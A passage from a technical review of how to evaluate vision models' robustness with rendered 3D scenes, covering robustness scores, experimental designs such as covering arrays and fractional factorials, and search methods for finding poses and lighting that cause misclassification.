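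For small objects, the result depended on the model version. ConvNeXt was far ahead in the small model size and in the two versions with more training data, where the gap became large once the object shrank below 0.6 of full size. In the other two versions the networks were about equal, with Swin slightly ahead on the smallest objects. The small Swin may also be unusually weak for its kind. Its successor, Swin V2, did much better at the same model size in every test except occlusion, though it takes slightly larger images, which should help with small objects. These results support preferring particular ConvNeXt models over particular Swin models more than they support a general claim about convolutional networks and transformers.

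Occlusion was the exception, with Swin slightly ahead, and larger networks and more training data generally helped both kinds.

The conserved-prediction rate does not completely remove the rendering shift. It excludes objects that the model fails to recognise when rendered, but keeps those the model barely recognises. If rendering reduces the decision margin on an object from 3 to 0.5, a small turn may cause an error that would not happen with a photograph. The group's check with networks fine-tuned on the rendered objects gave similar results for rotation, which is somewhat reassuring.

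### Comparing models on the same objects

Another weakness of the conserved-prediction rate is that it can be higher for a less accurate model. Suppose two models are tested on 100 objects, first in the reference condition and then from above. Model A recognises 80 in the reference condition and 56 of those from above. Model B recognises 50 and then 43 of those. Neither model recognises from above any object it missed in the reference condition. Raw accuracy from above is higher for A, at 56% against 43%, but the conserved-prediction rate is higher for B, at 86% against 70%.

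It would be a mistake to conclude that B is more robust. B may have recognised only the easiest objects, in which case its rate comes from an easier test. Suppose that A recognised all 50 of B's objects and 30 harder ones:

| Objects | Number | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised by both in the reference condition | 50 | 46 (92%) | 43 (86%) |
| Recognised only by A | 30 | 10 (33%) | not scored |
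| All that count towards the model's own rate | 80 for A, 50 for B | 56 (70%) | 43 (86%) |

On the objects that both models recognise, A is better. Its overall rate is lower only because it is also scored on 30 objects that B never recognised. But the totals would be the same if A still recognised just 26 of the 50 shared objects and all 30 of the others, and in that case B would be more robust on the shared objects. The experimenter therefore has to compare the models on the shared objects.

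With this solution, each additional model can only shrink the shared set of objects, and one weak model can reduce it to a few easy ones. The number of remaining objects is therefore worth reporting, along with each model's own rate.

Another solution is to choose objects that nearly every model recognises to begin with. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, selected objects that a ResNet-50 classified correctly when upright. They used rotations within 10 degrees of upright as the reference condition, and the models they tested did better on these images than on ImageNet's test images.

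Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, used an EfficientNet, a convolutional network, to select 51 objects and left that network out of the comparison. The task was to choose between two labels. Four of the five classifiers got every upright object right and the fifth missed one, so raw accuracy on the rotated objects was almost the same as a conserved-prediction rate on a shared set.

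The group also used EfficientNet to select the rotated views, including 45 that it had misclassified, which could have made the test unfairly hard for similar networks. The best classifier scored 70.1% on all the rotated views but 82% on those that EfficientNet had classified correctly. The group's main conclusion, that people do better than these classifiers, held in both cases, but the size of the gap depended on the choice of views.

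### Other scores

The simplest alternative is to subtract the accuracy after the change from the accuracy in the reference condition. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) uses this accuracy gap on rendered objects from 54 categories. The gap is easy to understand, but a model that starts with low accuracy can lose only a few points. When the researchers trained only a final layer on top of each model, changes of pose lowered CLIP's accuracy by 42.4 points and that of MAE, a model pretrained to fill in missing parts of images, by only 13.8. But MAE had started at 21.1% and CLIP at 72.2%, so MAE kept about 35% of its original accuracy and CLIP about 41%. When the researchers fine-tuned each whole model, MAE started at 73.3% and its gap grew to 50.5 points, almost the same as CLIP's 50.8.

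A fall in accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, asked vision-language models multiple-choice questions about photographs and then altered the photographs slightly. These were 2D changes, not rendered ones, but the scores work in the same way. When the group shifted the photographs sideways or up and down, 694 of the right answers of one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, became wrong and 618 of its wrong answers became right, out of 27,944 trials. The results of this experiment look very different depending on the score:

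| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 0.3 percentage points |
| Conserved-prediction rate | 96.0% |
| Flip rate (share of trials in which the answer changed) | 6.2% |
| Share of photographs with at least one changed answer | 16.8% |

The fall in accuracy is useful for predicting how many more errors a change will cause overall. The conserved-prediction rate measures how reliably a model keeps recognising what it already recognises, but it doesn't count the errors that the change corrects. The flip rate measures consistency by counting every change of answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another, and it doesn't require correct labels. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a flip rate of zero, which is the best possible score, so the flip rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

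The decision margin can reveal a weakness before any answer changes. In the earlier mug example, the margin fell from 2.1 to 0.7 at 45 degrees while the answer stayed the same. The margin also works for objects that the model gets wrong from the start, so there is no need to discard those objects. Wani and colleagues define the margin slightly differently, as the lead of whichever answer the model chose, so theirs measures how strongly the model favors its answer but not whether the answer is right. Margins are best for comparing scene factors within one model. If one network's scores are all twice as large as another's, its margins are also twice as large, even though both networks give identical answers.

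For safety, the worst result over a range may matter more than the average. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives a model credit for a text item only if it is right on the original and every altered version. For a rendered mug, the equivalent would be to require the right answer at every angle. This is much stricter than reporting accuracy at the worst angle. If a model misidentifies each of 24 objects at only one of 24 angles, and that angle is different for each object, its accuracy is 96% at every angle, but no object passes the strict test. Adding angles can lower the strict score but never raise it, so results from tests with 5-degree and 15-degree steps are not comparable.

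Scores for vision-language models need one more correction, because these models can sometimes answer correctly from the question alone. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) divides the fall in accuracy under a distortion by the model's visual gain, which is its accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. A result of 100% means the distortion has removed all the benefit of the image.

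This score can also mislead when the visual gain is small. On a set of difficult reasoning questions about images, access to the image raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, by only 7.1 points. Because the model hardly used the images, it lost little accuracy when they were distorted. It had the best normalised score of nine models and did slightly better on distorted images than on clean ones. But its error rate on the distorted images, relative to a common baseline, was higher than that of five of the other eight models.

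Many of these disagreements would be easier to resolve if experimenters published four counts for each setting: how many answers stayed right, became wrong, became right and stayed wrong. Readers could then calculate the accuracy, the drop in accuracy and the conserved-prediction rate themselves. Comparing models on shared objects also requires the results for each object, and calculating margins requires the raw scores. Both are easy to save during the test.

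## Deciding which scenes to render: single factors, combinations and coverage

After choosing the objects, the reference condition and the score, the experimenter still has to decide which scenes to render. Each added factor multiplies the number of possible scenes. Five factors with four settings each give 1,024 combinations per object, and a sixth raises this to 4,096. Statisticians call a factor's settings its levels, and they call the plan the experimental design when it specifies which combinations to test. For the five-factor example, the common designs compare as follows.

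| Design | Scenes it includes | Number per object | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | the reference condition and every change of a single factor from it | 16 | failures that need two changes together |
| Full factorial | all combinations | 1,024 | settings between the chosen levels |
| Fractional factorial with two levels per factor | a balanced half of the 32 combinations | 16 | the other two levels, and interactions of three or more factors |
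| Pairwise covering array | a set in which every pair of levels occurs at least once | 16 | failures that need three or more particular settings |
| Space-filling | points scattered over the whole range of every factor | any | failures confined to a small region |

### One factor at a time or every combination

*PUG* includes both of the first two designs. Its animal dataset is a full factorial with 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera directions:

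$$70\times 64\times 3\times 4\times 4=215{,}040\ \text{images}$$

The ImageNet dataset changes one factor at a time. Each of its 724 objects appears on 64 backgrounds, from 18 camera orientations, in 18 orientations of its own, at 6 sizes, with 9 textures and under 7 colours of light. These numbers add up instead of multiplying, so there are only 122 images per object and 88,328 in all. A full grid, with the default size as a seventh size, would need

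$$64\times 18\times 18\times 7\times 9\times 7=9{,}144{,}576\ \text{images per object}$$

At about one second per image, 64 GPUs could render the actual dataset in 23 minutes, but they would need more than three years to render the full grid for all 724 objects. Even this grid would leave out many poses, because the object turns about only one axis at a time. Its 18 orientations are six turns about each of three axes, and the same is true of the camera. Including all combinations of these turns would increase the grid to about 1.3 billion images per object.

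The animal dataset could include every combination only because it has few factors, most with few levels. It does not vary the lighting, for example. The ImageNet dataset covers more factors in more detail, and its results are easy to interpret because each scene differs from the reference condition in only one way.

The results of a one-factor-at-a-time design also depend heavily on the reference condition. The ImageNet dataset uses two reference conditions, varying most factors in a plain salt flat but the light in an opera house. ResNet-50 recognised 13.6% of the objects under the different lights, compared with between 22.9% and 38.1% when any other factor varied. The lower figure could be due to the light or to the opera house, which may itself make the objects harder to recognise, and these averages do not separate the two explanations. The dataset includes white light among the seven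 colours, so readers can check by comparing the coloured lights with white light in the same building.

### Failures that need two changes

Leclerc and colleagues found a failure that a one-factor-at-a-time design would probably have missed. They rendered an orange in random poses at several zoom levels on several backgrounds, and averaged the classifier's accuracy for each pairing of zoom and background. The classifier was generally very accurate at 2x zoom, but at that zoom it failed in one well-lit mountain scene. A one-factor-at-a-time design would have changed the zoom only on the reference background and the background only at the reference zoom, so it would not have rendered the enlarged orange in the mountains.

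This is an interaction, because the effect of the zoom depends on the background. With two levels of each factor, its size is

$$I=(m_{11}-m_{01})-(m_{10}-m_{00})$$

where *m* is the average score. The first index is 1 for the enlarged orange and 0 for the ordinary size, and the second is 1 for the mountains and 0 for an ordinary background. The first bracket is the effect of zooming in among the mountains, and the second is its effect elsewhere. In this experiment the panorama also lit the orange, so the zoom may have interacted with the light rather than the scenery.

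Two changes can also cause a failure together when their effects on the decision margin don't interact. Suppose the margin is 1.5 in the reference condition, and raising the camera and dimming the lamp each lower it by 1.0. After either change alone the margin is 0.5 and the answer is right, but after both it is −0.5 and the answer is wrong. An experimenter who tested each change separately and recorded only right and wrong answers would find no problem with either, but one who recorded the margins could predict the failure by adding the two effects. This prediction works only when the effects are additive, so it would have missed the failure in the orange example.

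In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how often single-change tests miss such failures, using four vision-language models and 1,500 questions about photographs. They used image distortions and typing errors instead of changes to a 3D scene, but the design problem is the same. Every question came with 20 altered photographs, 20 altered wordings and all 400 combinations of the two. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 658 questions correctly in the original and in all 40 versions with a single change. It got 170 of these (26%) wrong in at least one combination, although it failed on only 0.4% of all the combined versions. For the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the corresponding share of questions was 29%.

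These shares are high partly because each question gave a model 400 chances to fail, and a larger set of combinations would probably have raised them further. Random variation between runs explains little of the result. When the researchers repeated these two models' failed trials, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of successful trials failed when repeated.

### Covering every pair of settings

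A covering array is a compromise between testing single changes and testing every combination of changes. A pairwise array includes every combination of levels of any two factors in at least one scene. Each scene covers many pairs, which keeps the array small. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives an example in which 10 of a software system's 81 possible configurations cover all the pairs.

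The two factors with the most levels set a lower limit on the size of a pairwise array. For the ImageNet dataset in PUG, the 64 backgrounds and 18 camera orientations form 1,152 pairs, so the array would need at least that many images per object. That is more than nine times the size of the existing dataset, but a tiny fraction of the full grid. At the speed given above, 1,152 images of each object would take less than four hours on 64 GPUs.

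The method comes from software testing. According to *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), studies of real software found that tests of two- to four-way combinations can reveal more than 90% of failures. The same paper applied covering arrays to driving scenes in a simulator, and combined them with other methods because a fault may depend on more factors than the array covers. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch turned to combinatorial testing for pedestrian detection because clothing, time of day, type of intersection, background and weather have far too many combinations for a complete test set. Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2021) tested driving networks with combinations of simple image transformations.

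The software result may not carry over to vision models. If two settings together trigger a bug in a program, the program will usually fail whenever they are combined. A classifier may fail on one mug under dim light from above but recognise another under the same light, so one correctly classified scene with that pair of settings is weak evidence that the pair is safe.

Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of the image change, and of the text change, as four factors and built 64 pairwise arrays with 25 combinations each. The table uses their data to compare how many of the 170 vulnerable questions for Qwen3-VL-8B each strategy would have found with 25 tests per question.

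| Order of testing | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| Random | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 68% |
| Combinations on which three other models had failed most | 80% |

For each of the four models, testing the strongest changes first found more failures than the best of the 64 covering arrays. This makes sense because a covering array spreads its tests over weak and strong changes alike, while failures were more common among the strong ones. But of the questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly in all 25 combinations at maximum strength, it still got 11% wrong in at least one milder combination. The typing errors fell on different letters at each strength, so a stronger version was not always harder.

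Tests of pairs are better at predicting average accuracy. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) applied three kinds of change to the inputs of five models, four of them for images, with six levels per change including "none". This gives 216 combinations: one without changes, 15 with one change, 75 with two and 125 with three. The researchers trained a random forest, a predictor made of many decision trees, on the 91 combinations with at most two changes and used it to estimate accuracy for the rest. More than 90% of its errors were within 10 percentage points, but this figure covers all 216 combinations, including those used for training. In the region where all three changes were strong, which was not in the training data, the largest error in average accuracy was 10.9 points. Training on combinations with few changes also gave better predictions than training on the same number of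 random ones.

This is consistent with Wan and Wang's results, since failures on individual inputs can be scattered even though average accuracy tends to vary smoothly as changes accumulate.

To test whether two changes act independently, the group also suggests multiplying the accuracy under one by the accuracy under the other and comparing the product with the accuracy under both. This test is misleading for a model that makes errors in the reference condition. With a reference accuracy of 82%, two harmless changes would each leave accuracy at 82%, but the predicted accuracy for both together would be 67%. Dividing all three accuracies by the reference accuracy before applying the test fixes the problem.

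### Fractional designs and aliasing

A fractional factorial design also uses only part of the full grid, but its purpose is to estimate the effects of the factors. In its simplest form, each factor has two levels, − and +. The main effect of a factor is the average score at + minus the average score at −. Leaving out part of the grid causes aliasing, where two effects can't be told apart because they always change together in the chosen scenes.

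Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, recommends such designs for vision models. The example tests five factors with eight scenes instead of the full 32, and the paper says this smaller design leaves the main effects unconfounded. The experimenter combines factors A, B and C in all eight ways, then sets D to the product of A and B, and E to the product of A and C. The factor names and results in the table below are invented. The model fails only when the camera is high and the light is dim.

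| Scene | A: high camera | B: dim light | C: cluttered background | D = AB: small object | E = AC: turned object | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | right |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | right |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | right |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | wrong |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | right |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | right |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | right |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | wrong |

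The model gets half of the high-camera scenes wrong and none of the low-camera ones. The result for dim light is the same. But the model also gets half of the small-object scenes wrong and none of the large-object ones, although size has no effect at all. The design makes D positive exactly when A and B have the same sign, so the main effect of size is aliased with the interaction between camera and light. The other main effects have the same problem:

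| Main effect | Two-factor interactions aliased with it |
|---|---|
| A | BD and CE |
| B | AD |
| C | AE |
| D | AB |
| E | AC |

Statisticians use a design's resolution to describe how serious its aliasing is. At Resolution III, some main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions. At Resolution IV, no main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions, but some of these interactions are aliased with one another. At Resolution V, no main effect or two-factor interaction is aliased with any other. Sarkar's supplement labels the eight-scene design Resolution IV, but the design is Resolution III.

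No other eight-scene design of this kind would do better. Eight scenes allow only seven independent comparisons, and the five main effects use five of them. A's interactions with the other four factors need four different comparisons, because two of them could coincide only if two factors always changed together. The total needed is therefore nine, so at least two of the interactions must coincide with main effects. With 16 scenes, the experimenter can set E to the product of A, B, C and D, which gives Resolution V.

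Aliasing may do little harm when interactions are small. *Comparing Simulated Emission from Molecular Clouds Using Experimental Design* (2014) compared an eight-run fraction with the full factorial for four properties of simulated gas clouds. The significant effects agreed in direction and relative size, but the statistical evidence for them was weaker in the fraction. A fractional design's advantage over random selection can also be small. In simulated data with eight two-level factors, *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) reported a mean squared error of 0.14 for a Resolution V design with 64 runs and 0.16 for random combinations.

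When a rendered test has few factors, aliasing is often avoidable because every combination can be rendered. At one second per image, all 32 combinations of five two-level factors take about half a minute per object. Fractional designs become more useful as the number of factors grows or rendering slows down.

### Diagnosing a model with designed experiments

Sarkar's larger proposal is to use the test results to choose new training images. Sarkar first measures how the model's loss, a number that is higher for worse answers, varies with each factor. The statistical method is one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which computes

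$$F=\frac{\sum_{l} n_l(\bar\ell_l-\bar\ell)^2/(L-1)}{\sum_{l}\sum_{i\in l}(\ell_i-\bar\ell_l)^2/(N-L)}$$

for a factor with *L* levels. *N* is the number of images, *n_l* the number at level *l*, *ℓ_i* the loss on image *i*, *ℓ̄_l* the average loss at level *l*, and *ℓ̄* the overall average. The top measures how much the average loss differs between levels, and the bottom how much the loss varies within a level. If the factor has no effect, *F* should be near 1.

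Sarkar then sorts the problems into two types. A factor has a coverage gap if the model does much worse at levels that were rare or absent in training, and the remedy is to add varied training images at those levels. A nuisance factor without a coverage gap counts as a shortcut if its *F* is statistically significant. The remedy is then to train on pairs of images that differ only in that factor, and to penalize the model if its internal features differ between the two.

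The experiments did not use the eight-scene design. The first two audits used 5,000 and 400 balanced images, so aliasing did not distort their results, but the audits do not show that a few scenes are enough.

In the first experiment, a small network classified simple 2D shapes. Sarkar planted two faults in its training set. Squares were always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and the shapes appeared at only 5 of 40 orientations. The audit correctly identified orientation as a coverage gap, with an *F* of 45.9. Horizontal position, the planted shortcut, had an *F* of only 2.1, less than the 5.8 for shape size, which Sarkar had not manipulated.

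The signal is probably weak because the shortcut is an interaction between position and shape, and one-way ANOVA tests only main effects. A network that answers "square" for everything on the left gets squares right there, and ellipses and hearts wrong. If every shape is equally common at every position, the network makes about the same number of errors everywhere, so its average loss hardly depends on position. Sarkar acknowledges that strong interactions may need a larger analysis, and many shortcuts probably involve them. The stated rule also flags too many factors. Size and vertical position were both significant nuisance factors, so the rule should have counted them as shortcuts unless they had coverage gaps, but the paper gives them no label.

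The second experiment used a network that assigns every pixel of a generated scene to one of four classes. In its training scenes, only the material of the objects varied, while lighting, background, camera angle and occlusion stayed fixed. Background complexity had by far the highest *F*, at 89.8, and Sarkar classified it as a shortcut. But *F* cannot distinguish a shortcut from a coverage gap. Because the training backgrounds were all plain, the network may have learned that anything with a pattern is an object, which would be a shortcut, or it may never have learned to handle complex backgrounds, which would be a coverage gap.

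Sarkar then continued training both networks with extra images. The score for the second experiment is mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes.

| Extra training images | Shapes: accuracy | Scenes: mean intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 0.948 |
| Targeted, with the penalty | 75.1% | 0.998 |
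| Targeted, without the penalty | 79.0% | 0.9995 |
| Random sampling of all factors | 82.4% | 1.000 |
| Domain randomization | 85.1% | 1.000 |

The targeted images helped a great deal, but sampling evenly from the whole range helped more and needed no diagnosis. Domain randomization, or training on widely varied scenes, is one form of such sampling. Sarkar calls the last two rows of the shapes experiment "oracle" references because they use the full balanced data. But anyone with a controllable generator can sample its settings evenly, so these rows are a fair comparison for targeting. Targeting might still be worthwhile when there are too many factors for even sampling to cover, but these experiments do not test that.

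After training with the penalty, the networks' sensitivity appeared to move to other factors. In the scene experiment, the *F* for background fell from 89.8 to 9.8, while the *F* for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5 and the *F* for light intensity rose from 10.3 to 97.6. In the shapes experiment, the *F* for size rose from 5.8 to 26.3. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that the network reuses freed capacity for other cues.

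The increases in the scene experiment may look more serious than they are. *F* is a ratio, so it can become very large when a network makes few errors and most of them occur at one camera angle. The scene network scored 0.998, so camera angle can have lowered its score only slightly. The shapes network still made many errors, so its result is harder to dismiss. The reported audits cover only training with the penalty, so they do not show whether the penalty caused the shift.

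The third experiment tested whether the audit could detect a faulty generator. Sarkar compared a correct generator of coloured shapes with one in which the "style" setting also changed the shape's size, by up to 30%. With the faulty generator, the *F* for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, and the *F* for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. The *F* for shape also fell, from 8.7 to 4.6, although the fault did not involve shape. This kind of check is useful because a renderer's setting may change properties other than the one it is named after, but measuring the object's size in the images would reveal this fault more directly.

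### Spreading scenes over the whole range

Galella and colleagues varied all nine of the MAPS scene factors at once. A full grid with only three levels per factor would have needed 19,683 images per mesh. They instead rendered 5,000 by Latin hypercube sampling, a space-filling method. It divides the range of each factor into as many equal intervals as there are images, uses every interval once, and combines the intervals of different factors at random. If each factor's range runs from 0 to 1, the setting of factor *j* in image *i* is

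$$\theta_{ij}=\frac{\pi_j(i)-u_{ij}}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of images, *π_j* is a random ordering of the numbers from 1 to *N*, and *u_ij* is a random number between 0 and 1. The 5,000 images therefore include 5,000 different camera distances and 5,000 different light powers, and each image provides information about all nine factors.

The method guarantees even coverage of each factor separately, but not of their combinations. If each range is divided into thirds, the nine factors define 19,683 regions, so 5,000 images leave at least 14,683 of them empty.

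To estimate the effects, Galella and colleagues fitted two regression models to the decision margin *m* for every combination of classifier and mesh. The first is linear and gives each factor a single slope. The second adds curves and interactions between pairs of factors:

$$m=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j\theta_j+\sum_j\beta_{jj}\theta_j^2+\sum_{j<k}\beta_{jk}\theta_j\theta_k+\varepsilon$$

The squared terms matter when a model does badly at both ends of a range. If the margin is low from the side and from directly above but high in between, the slope may be close to zero even though camera height has a large effect. The products measure interactions, and *ε* is the variation the equation doesn't explain.

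The group represented angles that wrap around, such as the camera's direction around the object, by their sine and cosine, so that 359 degrees is close to 0 degrees. The second model has many overlapping terms, so the group fitted it by ridge regression, which keeps the estimates stable by penalising large coefficients. The group then tested both models on images left out of the fitting. To score a factor in the second model, it added the absolute values of all the coefficients that involve the factor.

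A regression of this kind summarises broad trends well, but its smooth curve would average away a failure confined to a few settings, such as the orange at one zoom level in one scene. The images for which the regression's predictions are far off are therefore worth inspecting individually.

### Why rankings depend on the ranges

Galella and colleagues found that camera distance had the largest average linear effect on the margin, well ahead of the lighting factors. Any ranking like this depends on how far the experimenter allowed each factor to vary. The group put all variables on a common scale before fitting, so the coefficient it reports for a factor in the linear model is

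$$b_j=\beta_j\,\frac{s_j}{s_m}$$

where *β_j* is the change in the margin per unit of the factor, *s_j* is the standard deviation of the factor's settings, and *s_m* is that of the margin. For evenly spread settings, *s_j* is proportional to the width of the range.

MAPS varied the camera distance from 1 to 8 units, so an object at the farthest distance looks about an eighth as wide as at the nearest and covers roughly a sixty-fourth of the area. If the range were 1 to 2, *s_j* would be a seventh as large, and so would the reported coefficient if the slope and *s_m* stayed the same. Light power ranged from 0.1 to 1, and extending that range to complete darkness would have made light look more important.

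ANOVA results also depend on the ranges, and *F* grows with the number of images even if the effect stays the same size. A ranking is most useful when the ranges come from the conditions in which the model will be used, such as the distances at which a particular robot sees objects. A curve of accuracy against distance is even more informative, because readers can look up the part of the range that concerns them.

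A design can estimate the effect of a factor only if the rendering program lets the experimenter change that factor. For example, no number of MAPS images would show the effects of texture or occlusion.

A factor the experimenter does not control can also vary unnoticed. PUG does not filter out views in which something blocks the object, so changing the background may sometimes hide part of it. The effect of occlusion would then be mistaken for an effect of the background.

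## Searching for the scenes in which a model fails

The designs described so far fix the list of scenes in advance. In a search, the experimenter uses the model's previous answers to choose the next scene, moving towards settings where the model does worse. A search is good at finding rare failures, but it can't estimate how common they are.

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of all scenes. The chance that *n* random scenes include at least one failure is

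$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model fails on 0.01% of scenes, 5,000 random scenes have only a 39% chance of including a failure. A search might find one within a few hundred renderings, but that would not show whether the failure rate is 0.01% or 10%. Random scenes can be used to estimate the rate. If 5,000 of them contain no failure, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.06%.

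### From random draws to gradients

All the common searches look for a setting *θ* that minimizes some quantity *ℓ*, such as the decision margin. Random search draws settings at random, renders each one and keeps the worst. It needs only the model's outputs, and its draws also serve as a random sample. However, it doesn't use near misses to choose later settings.

Gradient descent does learn from them. One version estimates the slope by finite differences, which means raising and lowering each factor *j* by a tiny amount and comparing the results:

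$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta_j}\approx\frac{\ell(\theta+\tfrac{h}{2}e_j)-\ell(\theta-\tfrac{h}{2}e_j)}{h}$$

Here *h* is the size of the change and *e_j* means that only factor *j* changes. The search then takes a small step downhill and repeats. Each step requires two renderings per factor.

Evolutionary search does not require gradients. Galella and colleagues used one such method, CMA-ES, to find settings where a classifier succeeds, and an experimenter can use it to find failures by reversing the ranking of candidates. Because CMA-ES relies on rankings, it copes well when the score changes erratically.

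A differentiable renderer calculates the slopes for all the factors in one backward pass, however many there are. The edges of objects, mentioned earlier, cause trouble even in a single pixel. Suppose a white mug covers a fraction *s* of the pixel's width and a black wall fills the rest. The pixel's brightness is *s*, so it changes as the mug's edge moves. A path tracer estimates this brightness by averaging random points within the pixel. Each point lands on either the mug or the wall, and a tiny movement of the edge almost never changes which. Every point therefore has a derivative of zero, so the renderer calculates a derivative of zero for the pixel even though it estimates the brightness correctly.

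The correct derivative has two parts, which Beilharz and Wallis write roughly as

$$\frac{dI}{d\theta}=\int_{\Omega}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial\theta}\,d\mu+\int_{\partial\Omega}\Phi\,(v\cdot n)\,d\xi$$

*I* is the brightness of the pixel, *Φ* is the light that a path carries to it, and *Ω* is the set of unobstructed paths. The first integral covers smooth changes, such as a surface that brightens as it turns towards a lamp. The second runs along the boundary *∂Ω*, where movement begins to block or unblock light, and *v·n* is the speed at which that boundary moves. In the mug example, the whole derivative comes from the second integral. Random paths almost never lie exactly on an edge, so the renderer needs a specific method for finding edges. Beilharz and Wallis used one that projects ordinary samples onto nearby edges.

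*Adversarial Robustness in Discontinuous Spaces via Alternating Sampling Descent* (2023) alternates CMA-ES with gradient steps to search over pose, lighting and materials.

### An early demonstration with strange poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) compared several of these searches in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They bought about 100 meshes and kept the best 30, each from a different ImageNet category found in traffic. Twenty were vehicles, and ten were street items such as traffic lights. Their main classifier, the convolutional network Inception-v3, recognised 83% of the renderings in ordinary upright views, so the meshes were not the cause of the failures that the searches found.

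The group then varied six numbers, three for the object's position and three for its rotation, against a plain background. When they chose these numbers at random, Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in only 3.09% of poses, though some poses showed vehicles upside down or very far away. Across all 30 objects, the model gave 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

To see how close the failures were to correct answers, the researchers started from 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changed one pose parameter at a time. A random new pitch (a forward or backward tilt) caused an error in 83% of cases, and a random sideways shift did so in 42%. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees of pitch or a sideways shift of two pixels.

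The searches had the harder task of making the classifier give one particular wrong label. For each object, the targets were the 50 wrong labels that random draws had produced most often.

| Search | Target label reached (median) | Highest probability of target label (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, limited to promising distances | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

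The finite-difference search may have done better partly because it rendered more images. Every search had 100 iterations, but random search tries only one new pose per iteration, while the finite-difference search needed 18 renderings. It needed that many because it represented each angle by its sine and cosine, which gave it nine numbers to vary. The differentiable renderer gave noisy gradients and lower-quality images, and Alcorn and colleagues warn that its result is not directly comparable with the others. It was also an early design that handled edges by interpolation, so its poor result is weak evidence about current renderers.

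The group also tested whether other models misclassified the same poses as Inception-v3. Using 1,350 of Inception-v3's confident errors per object, it found that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. These rates are weak evidence that errors transfer between models, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. The wrong labels are more informative. When ResNet-50 was wrong, it gave the same label as Inception-v3 27.7% of the time, far more often than chance would produce with 1,000 categories. AlexNet did so 10.1% of the time. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs, misclassified 75.5% of the poses for the 13 objects whose categories it was trained to detect.

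Training AlexNet on the bad poses helped only a little with objects outside the training set. Its error on random poses of the 30 training objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same categories it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

Alcorn and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the models' failures. The training images may lack unusual poses because photographers rarely capture them, or the models may be fragile even around familiar poses.

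### Failures close to correct answers

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) removed the first cause by rendering their own training set of about half a million images of objects in 11 categories. They sampled the camera and light settings uniformly from known ranges. All the objects had the same plain material, and the background never changed. Any new setting within the ranges therefore came from the same distribution as the training images.

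CMA-Search starts from a random scene that the network classifies correctly, then runs CMA-ES, favouring candidate scenes for which the network assigns a low probability to the correct category. It stops at the first error or after 15 rounds.

The renderer was differentiable, but the group found that gradient descent worked poorly for finding errors in scenes with so few adjustable numbers. The table compares the results of CMA-Search with each network's accuracy on random scenes. The first two are convolutional networks designed to tolerate small image shifts, and the last three are transformers.

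| Network | Accuracy on random scenes | Failure found by moving the camera | Failure found by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

For the ResNet-18 without pretraining, the camera failures were on average only 1.8% of the camera's range from the starting point, and the lighting failures 6.5%. But the camera search succeeded more often on networks that were less accurate on random scenes, with slight exceptions among the transformers. Its success rate may therefore largely reflect how common errors already were. Madan and colleagues also found no clear pattern in the camera and light settings that caused errors. If errors make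 up a quarter of all scenes and are scattered everywhere, most correct scenes will have an error nearby.

The experiment shows that a model can fail often even when no camera angle or light is unfamiliar. A shortage of training data could still explain the failures, because each scene had between 21 and 54 adjustable numbers and each object had only 1,000 images. In a simpler experiment with lists of numbers instead of images, networks became robust once the training set was large enough, but going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the required size almost a hundredfold. In the 100-dimensional case, adding 20,000 of the failures to 100,000 training points made no difference.

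The journal version, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (2025), reports similar failures near photographs from ImageNet and Co3D. That evidence is weaker because nobody can define the distribution of internet photographs exactly.

### Regions of bad viewpoints

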